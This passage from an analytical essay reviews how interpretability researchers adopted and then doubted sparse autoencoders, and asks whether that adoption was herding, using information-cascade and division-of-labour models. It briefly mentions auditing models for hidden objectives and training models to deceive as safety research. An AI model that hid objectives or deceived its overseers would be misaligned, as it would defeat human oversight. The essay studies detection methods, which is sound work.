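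The forecasting site Manifold reproduces the full list in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Casper gave a 99 percent chance that people would inspect the texts that activate latents, 95 percent that the paper would steer the model with hand-picked latents, and 80 percent that it would include a hand-picked demonstration of some useful kind of task. The other seven were harder, and he gave each between 5 and 25 percent. They included matching existing methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour (25 percent), and finding and fixing a fault that the SAE's training data did not contain (5 percent).

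By his own assessment, the paper did the first three and none of the others. He calculated a score by adding 1 − p for each prediction that came true and subtracting p for each that did not. This is the same as subtracting the sum of the probabilities from the number of successes:

3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, but the shortfall was small. If the seven harder predictions were independent, his probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none would come true. The score is therefore weak evidence that the paper was disappointing, although the list was a good forecast of what kind of paper it would be.

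Casper's main criticism, which does not depend on the score, was that Anthropic kept publishing attractive examples instead of testing whether SAEs beat other methods on practical tasks. When a commenter asked whether steering Claude should count as a practical task, Casper replied that the researchers had not chosen the changes to Claude's behavior in advance or compared SAEs with other ways of making them. AxBench ran much of this comparison the following year, and SAEs did far worse than prompting.

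Another commenter had looked through examples for a latent that seemed to represent danger from advanced AI. Some passages that barely activated it were clearly about that danger, so the commenter doubted that such latents could reliably detect malicious behaviour. Google DeepMind's later experiment on harmful requests supported this doubt, since the best single latent was much worse than a linear probe. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted in June 2024, described the opposite problem with the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, which usually fired on text unrelated to the bridge, and argued that naming latents after their strongest examples could therefore give a false sense of security.

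Casper went further and wondered whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability research better than practical safety work did. He worried that the company's publicity encouraged people to think interpretability was solved, and cited a policy document that made that claim. Commenters replied that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for the false claim, and that Anthropic had been clear about how much work remained. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still thought that headline statements about interpretable features contributed to the misunderstanding.

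Others defended Anthropic's priorities. One commenter argued that it was important to know whether SAEs would work on a large model, and later added that independent researchers could test the method's robustness but could not run that scaling experiment. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have done the experiment first, but a weaker one for leaving out comparisons with simple methods, which would have needed far fewer resources than training the SAEs.

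A year later, Manifold settled a market on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, using a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. The market resolved to "no" because its creator presumed that this had not happened, and the creator invited objections. Three items already counted as done, so a "yes" required five of the seven difficult ones, and researchers could have achieved up to four of those without changing the result.

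Casper was sometimes optimistic, too. In October 2024, forecasters gave SAEs or a similar method a 63 percent chance of beating baselines on a practical task within a year, and he thought that was too low. His warning about missing comparisons held up better than his later optimism about their results, at least for the large tests of probing and steering in early 2025.

### The strong feature hypothesis

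In August 2024, Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who worked on SAEs, questioned the theory behind them in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024). He distinguished two versions of the idea that models represent features as directions. The weak version, for which he thought there was considerable evidence, applies to some or many features, while the strong version applies to all or nearly all of them.

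He thought researchers often relied on the strong version without defending it. They also tended to assume that a person could understand each direction by itself. If both assumptions were true, a long enough list of latents would completely describe the model, and an auditor could check the list for anything dangerous.

Smith gave examples of what such a list might miss. A program that repeats a step needs a variable to count the repetitions, and a language model could store a similar counter as a direction. The counter might not correspond to anything in the text, so a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to work out its purpose. The researcher would need to know the procedure that uses it.

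Other knowledge might not have a direction. Smith borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit representations, such as a written rule, and tacit ones, where a system only behaves as the rule describes. A chess-playing network could move its knights correctly through many small circuits and rules of thumb working together, without having a feature for how knights move. Adding more latents would not help in that case, because there would be no such feature to find.

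Smith also warned that larger dictionaries might start to memorise combinations of features, and illustrated this with the same colours and shapes that Leask and colleagues later used. In their 2025 experiments, Leask and colleagues found some evidence that larger SAEs for GPT-2 do combine features.

Smith's main argument is harder to judge. Engels and colleagues found that part of the SAE error hardly shrinks in larger dictionaries, which fits the idea that some of a model's information is not stored as sparse directions. But SAEs also fail on synthetic data in which every feature is a direction, so poor results don't show that the strong hypothesis is false. Smith also said SAEs could be worth studying even if the hypothesis was false.

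By then, he wrote, finding features had become the "dominant paradigm" in mechanistic interpretability and was taking up a large share of the field's people and resources. He wanted researchers to be clear about the bet they were making. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) raised similar doubts, acknowledging that methods for decomposing networks lack solid theoretical foundations. Its contributors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, so the criticism was now coming from people who had built and used SAEs as well as from sceptics.

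### Google DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority about a year after describing SAEs as the focus of its work. It announced the decision on 26 March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025).

Smith and colleagues got disappointing results from their own experiment on detecting harmful requests, but they say these results alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering. The tasks on which SAEs had clearly beaten other methods were mostly narrow or artificial. The team also saw problems in the latents themselves, including absorption and weak activations that did not fit a latent's apparent meaning,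 and doubted that researchers could fix them all.

They concluded from this that SAEs were unlikely to become a "magic bullet" that made models easy to understand with a little more work, and they took the same view of related methods such as transcoders. They argued that the large investment in SAEs had made most sense when it seemed that the method might transform the rest of interpretability. Since that now looked less likely, they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs.

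This admission deserves some weight, because the team had put a lot of effort into SAEs and had released Gemma Scope only seven months earlier. But it is a judgement about where researchers should spend their time after March 2025, based on evidence that was mostly less than a year old, and it doesn't imply that they should have chosen differently in 2023. "Over invested" is also an informed impression rather than a measurement, since the team didn't estimate how much effort had gone into SAEs or how much would have been right.

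The team did not recommend abandoning SAEs. It expected them to remain useful for investigating mysterious failures, and it saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign that researchers could fix at least some known faults. It advised people still working on SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more time finding out what limits SAEs on practical tasks. It also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, since users who have given up on finding the model's true features may accept slightly worse latents in return.

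The team chose other topics for its own work, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It said it might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on their main problems.

### Later critics and defenders

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader criticism in their essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that modern AI systems are too complex for researchers to explain by working up from small parts, and cited Google DeepMind's decision as one of several disappointments. They recommended starting instead from patterns spread across a whole network that correspond to its behaviour.

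AxBench partly supports this recommendation, because difference-in-means outperformed SAE latents there. But the argument from complexity applies to all of mechanistic interpretability. It is a reason to doubt the goal of a complete explanation, and has little bearing on whether SAEs deserved more attention than other methods with the same goal.

Nanda changed his view of the field more gradually. He had once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but in July 2025 he told the podcast host Wiblin that interpretability was one useful tool among many for AI safety. Wiblin summarises the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The pragmatic programme that Nanda's team published that December follows from this view, since researchers with modest hopes for a method have to show that it helps with particular problems.

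Sharkey had helped introduce SAEs, but Sharkey's group also gave up on them for theoretical reasons, according to *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an undated post on Adrià Garriga-Alonso's blog. The group began working on methods that decompose a model's weights, and therefore what the model does, instead of its activations.

The post defends SAEs. It describes strong excitement about them in 2023 and especially 2024, then growing discontent, and a turning point when Google DeepMind announced its decision. People had since told the author that SAEs don't work, which he calls an overcorrection. He argues that many latents are interpretable, and that researchers can still trace circuits with imperfect SAEs if they include the reconstruction error as a separate term. If that term contributes a lot to an answer, the SAE has missed something important.

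His case rests more on what SAEs might become than on what they do now. He admits they did not help his own interpretability research, and says they still explain only about 80 percent of the variance in activations. He hopes researchers will find a better theory of how models represent concepts, or better ways to train SAEs, such as using reinforcement learning to choose which latents are active. Both are plausible, but neither is much reason to use today's SAEs for a task where another method already works better.

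Other defenders made a narrower claim, that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts. In June 2025, Peng and colleagues released an early version of their position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), in response to the pessimism that followed negative results on probing and steering. Two months later, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used SAEs to explore collections of text, including to find differences between datasets and unexpected correlations within them. Its supervisors were "Lewis and Neel", presumably Smith and Nanda, so members of the team that had lowered the priority of SAE research were still helping others use SAEs.

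Anthropic kept SAEs at the centre of its work for longer than Google DeepMind did. It published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* on 13 March 2025, less than two weeks before Google DeepMind's announcement, and presented the auditing game partly as evidence that SAEs could help with a realistic safety problem. It later used SAE latents in audits of new Claude models and used transcoders to trace circuits, before introducing natural language autoencoders in 2026.

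The two companies judged SAEs on different evidence. Google DeepMind's team tested whether SAEs beat a linear probe at detecting something the team could already name, while Anthropic's auditors were looking for an objective they had not been told about. Anthropic could also train SAEs on its own commercial models and search their training data, which made exploratory work more valuable to it than to most outside researchers. Its continued use of SAEs is reasonable evidence that its researchers found them helpful in that setting, but weaker evidence that the rest of the field was right to adopt them so quickly.

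## Whether the adoption was herding

Researchers took up SAEs quickly and ran many of the important tests later. They may have been copying one another, or they may have read the same promising papers and reached the same conclusion. Both explanations could fit much the same publication dates, so distinguishing them requires a definition of herding that evidence could contradict.

### What would count as herding

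Researchers herd when they follow other people's choices instead of their own evidence. A researcher was herding if they would have worked on SAEs even if their own evidence had pointed the other way. Their decision then adds no information about SAEs, so a hundred such adopters provide no more evidence than the few people they followed.

Similar behaviour doesn't prove herding. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that economists use the word in several senses, and that people also come to act alike when they can see one another's evidence. In that case, each newcomer adds evidence to a shared pool and the group eventually settles on the right choice, whereas when people herd, newcomers stop adding to the pool.

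### How a cascade starts

Two economics papers explain how sensible people can end up herding. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) includes academics who choose a "hot" topic among its examples, but gives no data on them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls the process an informational cascade. It begins when a person does best to copy those who chose earlier, whatever that person's own information suggests.

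Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a method that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has privately run a test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. They can see earlier researchers' choices but not their test results, and anyone undecided follows their own test.

The first researcher follows their own test. So does the second, because if the two tests disagree they cancel out. If both adopt the method, the third researcher can infer that both tests were positive. Even if the third researcher's own test is negative, the evidence is two to one in favour and the method is still 70 percent likely to be good, so they adopt it whatever their test shows. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after them. If the first two researchers make different choices, their tests cancel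 out and the process starts again with the third.

A pair of researchers is right together with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and wrong together with probability 0.3² = 0.09. A cascade starts as soon as a pair agrees, so

chance that the cascade is wrong = 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155

A lone researcher would be wrong 30 percent of the time, while the cascade's error rate stays at 15.5 percent however many people join, so copying helps each person who does it. But a majority vote of eleven researchers who each followed their own test would be wrong only about 7.8 percent of the time. Even a thousand adopters in a cascade are only slightly more reliable than a majority vote of five independent researchers.

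The error rate depends on what undecided people do. Under Banerjee's rule, they follow their own test. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch have them toss a coin instead, which makes the second person's choice less informative and raises the error rate to about 24.7 percent.

A well-informed leader can make the group less reliable. If the first researcher's test is right 75 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time, the second researcher will follow the first even when their tests disagree, and so will all the others. The group then depends on one test and is wrong 25 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect reputation to matter in science too, because few scientists can check the evidence for every major theory and most have to accept other people's judgement.

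*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews laboratory experiments that paid people in this situation for correct answers. Groups mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Individuals sometimes acted on their own information when, according to the theory, they should have copied others, and this helped the people after them. But they also gave too much weight to the choices of people who were already in a cascade. A researcher who counted every SAE paper as an independent endorsement of the method could make the same mistake.

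### How well the model fits SAEs

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch looked for real cases in which people decide in sequence, see what others do but don't hear their reasons, and gain nothing from conformity itself. They also looked for behaviour that seems arbitrary and easily reversed. One of their examples is tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In the late 1960s and 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden, and medical opinion was the only explanation anyone could find for such differences.

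SAE researchers also decided in sequence, but they could see much more than one another's choices. The early papers described their methods and results in detail, and Nanda replicated Anthropic's work within weeks. Researchers were also not limited to one weak test. Zollman notes that if some people can obtain evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier choices, the group will eventually find the right answer. Anyone with enough time and compute could look for such evidence about SAEs, although most newcomers probably had to rely partly on other people's judgement.

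Another way to check for a cascade is to see how researchers respond to negative results. In the worked example, a cascade rests on only two tests. After one negative public result of the same quality, the next researcher whose own test was negative would be undecided, and so would follow their own evidence again. By March 2025, SAEs had done poorly in several public comparisons with simpler methods. If their popularity had rested on a cascade, many researchers should have switched quickly.

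Google DeepMind's team did switch, but it ran its own tests first, and other researchers were still publishing new work on SAEs in 2026. This is some evidence against a simple cascade. It isn't conclusive, because people could keep working on a method after losing their original reason for choosing it if they had unfinished projects or convenient tools.

### Crowding without copying

Too many researchers in a field can work on one method even if each of them has judged the evidence correctly. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) separates the question of which method is best from the community's problem of how to divide scientists among competing methods.

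Researchers can each have good reason to choose the same method even when the field would be more likely to find a solution if they split up. In an invented example, ten researchers each choose method A or method B. If n of them choose A, it succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), and if n choose B, it succeeds with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). A is more likely to succeed than B with the same number of people, so all ten might reasonably choose it. The field then has a 60 percent chance of finding a solution. If five choose each method, and the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance is 74 percent.

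Competition for credit can help spread researchers across methods. If everyone who works on a successful method shares the credit equally, each of the ten researchers on A can expect 6 percent of the credit for a success. One who moves alone to B can expect 20 percent. Kitcher showed that, under many assumptions, scientists who take account of one another's choices can end up pursuing a range of methods.

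Google DeepMind's team speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. That is a claim about crowding, and it could be true even if no researcher had ignored their own evidence.

### How sharing results can end exploration

Open communication protects researchers from cascades in which nobody can see anyone else's evidence, but it carries a different risk. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who think it is probably better try it. The treatment really is better, but both happen to get mildly discouraging results. Each result would occur 40 percent of the time if the treatment were better and 60 percent if it were worse.

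If all four share these results, each multiplies their odds in favour of the new treatment by (0.4/0.6)², or about 0.44. Their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again, and further work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their probability would have been 0.56, and they would have tried the new treatment again. The four researchers are not herding, because each uses all the evidence they have.

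In Zollman's computer simulations, groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results reached agreement faster but were more likely to settle on the worse option. Among six-person groups with only one member still trying the better option, the fully connected group was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round as the most reliable of the less connected groups.

This model gives more reason to worry about researchers abandoning SAEs too early than adopting them too early. In the model, people who wrongly favour a new method keep using it and so discover their mistake, while people who wrongly drop it learn nothing more about it. In practice, researchers who wrongly favour SAEs discover their mistake only if they compare SAEs with other methods.

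Early enthusiasm for SAEs could also have led researchers to drop other approaches too soon. Work on neurons may be an example, since researchers have recently returned to it, though its value is still disputed.

Limiting communication also helps in fewer cases than Zollman's first results suggested. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with many more settings and found that it helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few researchers, each collected little data, and the two options were almost equally good. In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. With larger differences, limiting communication usually just slowed the group down.

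Whether SAEs are good for steering a model towards a known concept is an easy problem in this sense, because prompting beat them by a wide margin in AxBench. More isolated research groups would probably have reached the same conclusion, only later. Whether SAEs help people discover unknown concepts is a harder problem. There have been few controlled comparisons so far, and a few early disappointments could mislead a closely connected field.

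People who keep working on SAEs despite the negative results could help the field even if they turn out to be wrong, because researchers who refuse to change their minds may keep alternative approaches alive. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) finds that either limited information or scientists with extreme beliefs can preserve this diversity, but that with both at once, the group never agrees.

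### A promising bet

The simplest alternative explanation to herding is that SAEs were a good bet. Superposition seemed to be a central obstacle, SAEs offered a way around it, and the early results were better than those for neurons. A researcher could think the method would probably fail and still choose to work on it because success would be so valuable.

If researchers were making a bet of this kind, they should have admitted their uncertainty, tested the method and cut back when the results were disappointing. Google DeepMind's team did all three, and justified its earlier investment in similar terms. Subhash and Josh, whose probing experiments produced poor results for SAEs, still think it reasonable to work on a more ambitious version of the method, since many scientific advances took years to become useful. But they say this is different from believing that current SAEs are great.

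Researchers' bet on SAEs explains their early investment better than it explains why systematic random controls came so late. Someone unsure about a method has good reason to start with informative tests that take little effort. Researchers may have had good reasons to build larger SAEs before running these controls, but uncertainty alone doesn't explain the delay.

### Free tools and large laboratories

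Researchers may also have adopted SAEs because free SAEs and software made them convenient to use. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope SAEs, and Neuronpedia published descriptions of many latents, so a researcher could begin an SAE project without training anything. If convenience drove adoption, work should have concentrated on the models with free SAEs, and some of it should have continued after the negative results because the tools were still available.

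Much of the later research fits this pattern. Kantamneni, Wu, Arad and their colleagues all used Google's Gemma 2 models, which had free SAEs. Neuronpedia also made it easier for Subhash and Josh to find flaws in datasets with an SAE than with a simpler method. Free SAEs and convenient tools are practical reasons to choose an SAE, even for someone who doesn't believe that its latents match the model's features.

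Economists distinguish the advantage of shared tools from a cascade. When a choice becomes more rewarding as more people make it, conformity grows stronger with time, whereas a cascade stays fragile. Shared tools can therefore explain why research on SAEs continued after disappointing results. But critics used the same tools, so convenience is a better explanation of why people studied SAEs than of what they believed about them.

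The largest companies influenced the field through their compute as well as their reputations. Because they had more compute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the largest SAEs, while most outside researchers worked with small models or used SAEs that the companies had released. This could have happened even if no one deferred to the companies' judgement.

The effect of reputation is harder to assess. If it mattered, researchers would have been more willing to adopt SAEs after a famous company endorsed them than after an unknown group published the same results. Adoption sped up after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, but that paper also contained new evidence and reached more readers than earlier work, and no study has separated these effects. Following Anthropic could also have been sensible, since its researchers could test SAEs on models that outsiders couldn't examine.

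### Mentors and easily measured improvements

Newcomers often enter AI safety research through programmes that pair them with an experienced mentor. One of the best known is MATS, where Nanda supervises interpretability researchers. If mentors spread the use of SAEs, their students should have chosen SAE projects more often than similar newcomers elsewhere and changed topics when their mentors did.

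Nobody has published that comparison, but Subhash and Josh's work shows that mentoring could spread criticism as well as interest. During their probing research in Nanda's MATS group, they believed at one point that only SAE probes could find certain flaws in a dataset. Nanda, who had helped make SAEs popular, suggested checking ordinary logistic regression too. To their surprise, it also worked, which weakened a positive result for SAEs.

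Small changes to SAEs were also easy to test and to turn into papers. Karvonen suggested in December 2024 that improving SAEs might be a good early task for automated AI researchers, because each idea gives a quick numerical result. If this convenience shaped the field, we would expect many new designs that improved the standard measurements but helped little with practical tasks.

This prediction fits the evidence well. Karvonen and colleagues listed nine recent designs when they announced SAEBench, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs were not significantly better for probing. But this pattern doesn't show why researchers worked on these designs. Many may have believed that better reconstruction would lead to better latents, which was a reasonable guess before SAEBench tested it.

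These explanations can all be partly true, and none of them rules out herding. A researcher might first notice SAEs because Anthropic used them, choose them because the tools were free, and then find good evidence for them.

### Critics who had built SAEs

The best evidence against herding is that many of the method's critics, including Nanda, Conmy, Rajamanoharan, Smith and Sharkey, had worked on it themselves. In a cascade, people make the same choice whatever their private evidence shows, so that evidence never becomes public. These researchers gathered and published evidence against their own earlier choices.

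Open disagreement also began early. By the middle of 2024, a newcomer could have read Casper's criticisms before deciding to work on SAEs.

Most of the systematic criticism of SAEs appeared after the companies had made their largest investments. This criticism shows that the field could correct itself, but it is weaker evidence about why people adopted SAEs in late 2023 and early 2024. A researcher might have adopted them largely because others had, and only later have run the tests that changed their mind. Researchers who published criticism may also be unrepresentative, since those who copied others and learned little would be less likely to publish anything memorable.

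The critical studies aren't fully independent of one another, either. Nanda contributed to several of them, and many tested the same Gemma Scope SAEs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated teams would be, just as widespread adoption is weaker evidence when researchers copy one another. A researcher who dropped SAEs only because Google DeepMind had would also be herding, as would one who adopted them only because Anthropic had.

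### Saliency maps and probes

At least twice before, interpretability researchers had adopted a method without first running good controls. One was the saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels that most influence a neural network's classification of a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced an influential version in 2013. Nearly five years later, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether several popular kinds of map depended on what the network had learned.

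"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. It also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed, so they couldn't have explained what the network had learned about the images. They looked convincing partly because they traced edges in the pictures. Other methods, including a simple one based on gradients, passed the tests.

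Heap and colleagues use the same basic idea in their work on SAEs for random networks, and the title of Korznikov and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* echoes that of the saliency paper. The saliency results gave researchers a way to reject some maps that had looked good, but they didn't discredit every method of that kind.

Probing classifiers had a similar history. Alain and Bengio proposed using linear classifiers to study a network's layers in 2016, and researchers soon trained probes to detect grammatical properties in language models. A probe may succeed because the model represents the property, or because the probe learned the task from its own training examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* introduced a test to separate these possibilities.

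They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The labels had nothing to do with grammar, so the probe could succeed only by memorising which label belonged to which word. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

Popular probes on the language model ELMo had low selectivity, so their high accuracy on grammar was weak evidence about the model. The control could also change a conclusion about which of ELMo's layers better represents parts of speech. Probes on the first layer identified them slightly more accurately, but probes on the second were much more selective.

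Systematic random controls on SAEs took 28 months to arrive, or about 38 months counting from the interim report of December 2022. Neither delay is unusually long compared with those for saliency maps and probes. But those two cases are well known partly because the controls came late, so they can't establish a normal delay. They also don't rule out herding, since researchers may have herded in those cases too.

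The precedents count against SAE researchers in one respect, because nobody had to invent the idea of a random control. Both papers were several years old by 2023, and Bricken and colleagues had already used a random control on a small scale.

The history of probes also shows that a method can survive this kind of criticism. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complex ones, and linear probes are now the standard baseline that SAEs often fail to outperform.

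### Data that could settle the question

An experiment could test for herding directly. Interpretability researchers would read a description of an unfamiliar method and its results, then say how they would divide six months of work between it and the alternatives. The experimenters would randomly vary whether the results were good or bad, and whether the description said that a leading company had adopted the method. Researchers would be herding if learning of the adoption made them almost indifferent to the results, whereas if they gave it some weight but still responded strongly to the results, they would be treating it as ordinary evidence. The experiment would show how researchers behave now, and would be only indirect evidence of how they behaved in 2023.

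The release of Gemma Scope, a set of free SAEs for Gemma 2, could help measure how much free tools affected the adoption of SAEs. A researcher could count SAE papers on Gemma 2 before and after the release in August 2024, and do the same for similar open models that had no free SAEs. If SAE research grew only on Gemma 2, convenience would probably explain much of the growth, whereas equal growth on the other models would suggest that the tools mattered less. The researcher could also count papers on other interpretability methods to see whether SAEs drew people away from them or brought more people into the field.

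Mentoring programmes may also hold useful records, because applicants often propose topics before they know who will supervise them. If many proposed other topics and switched to SAEs once they had a mentor, that would show the mentor's influence. If they had already chosen SAEs, the programme mainly attracted people already interested in them.

Unpublished work from 2023 and 2024 would be the most revealing evidence, because it would show what researchers knew when they adopted SAEs. Dated notes and abandoned projects could establish whether they had seen SAEs perform worse than simpler methods and kept using them because others did, or whether their own experiments had been encouraging.
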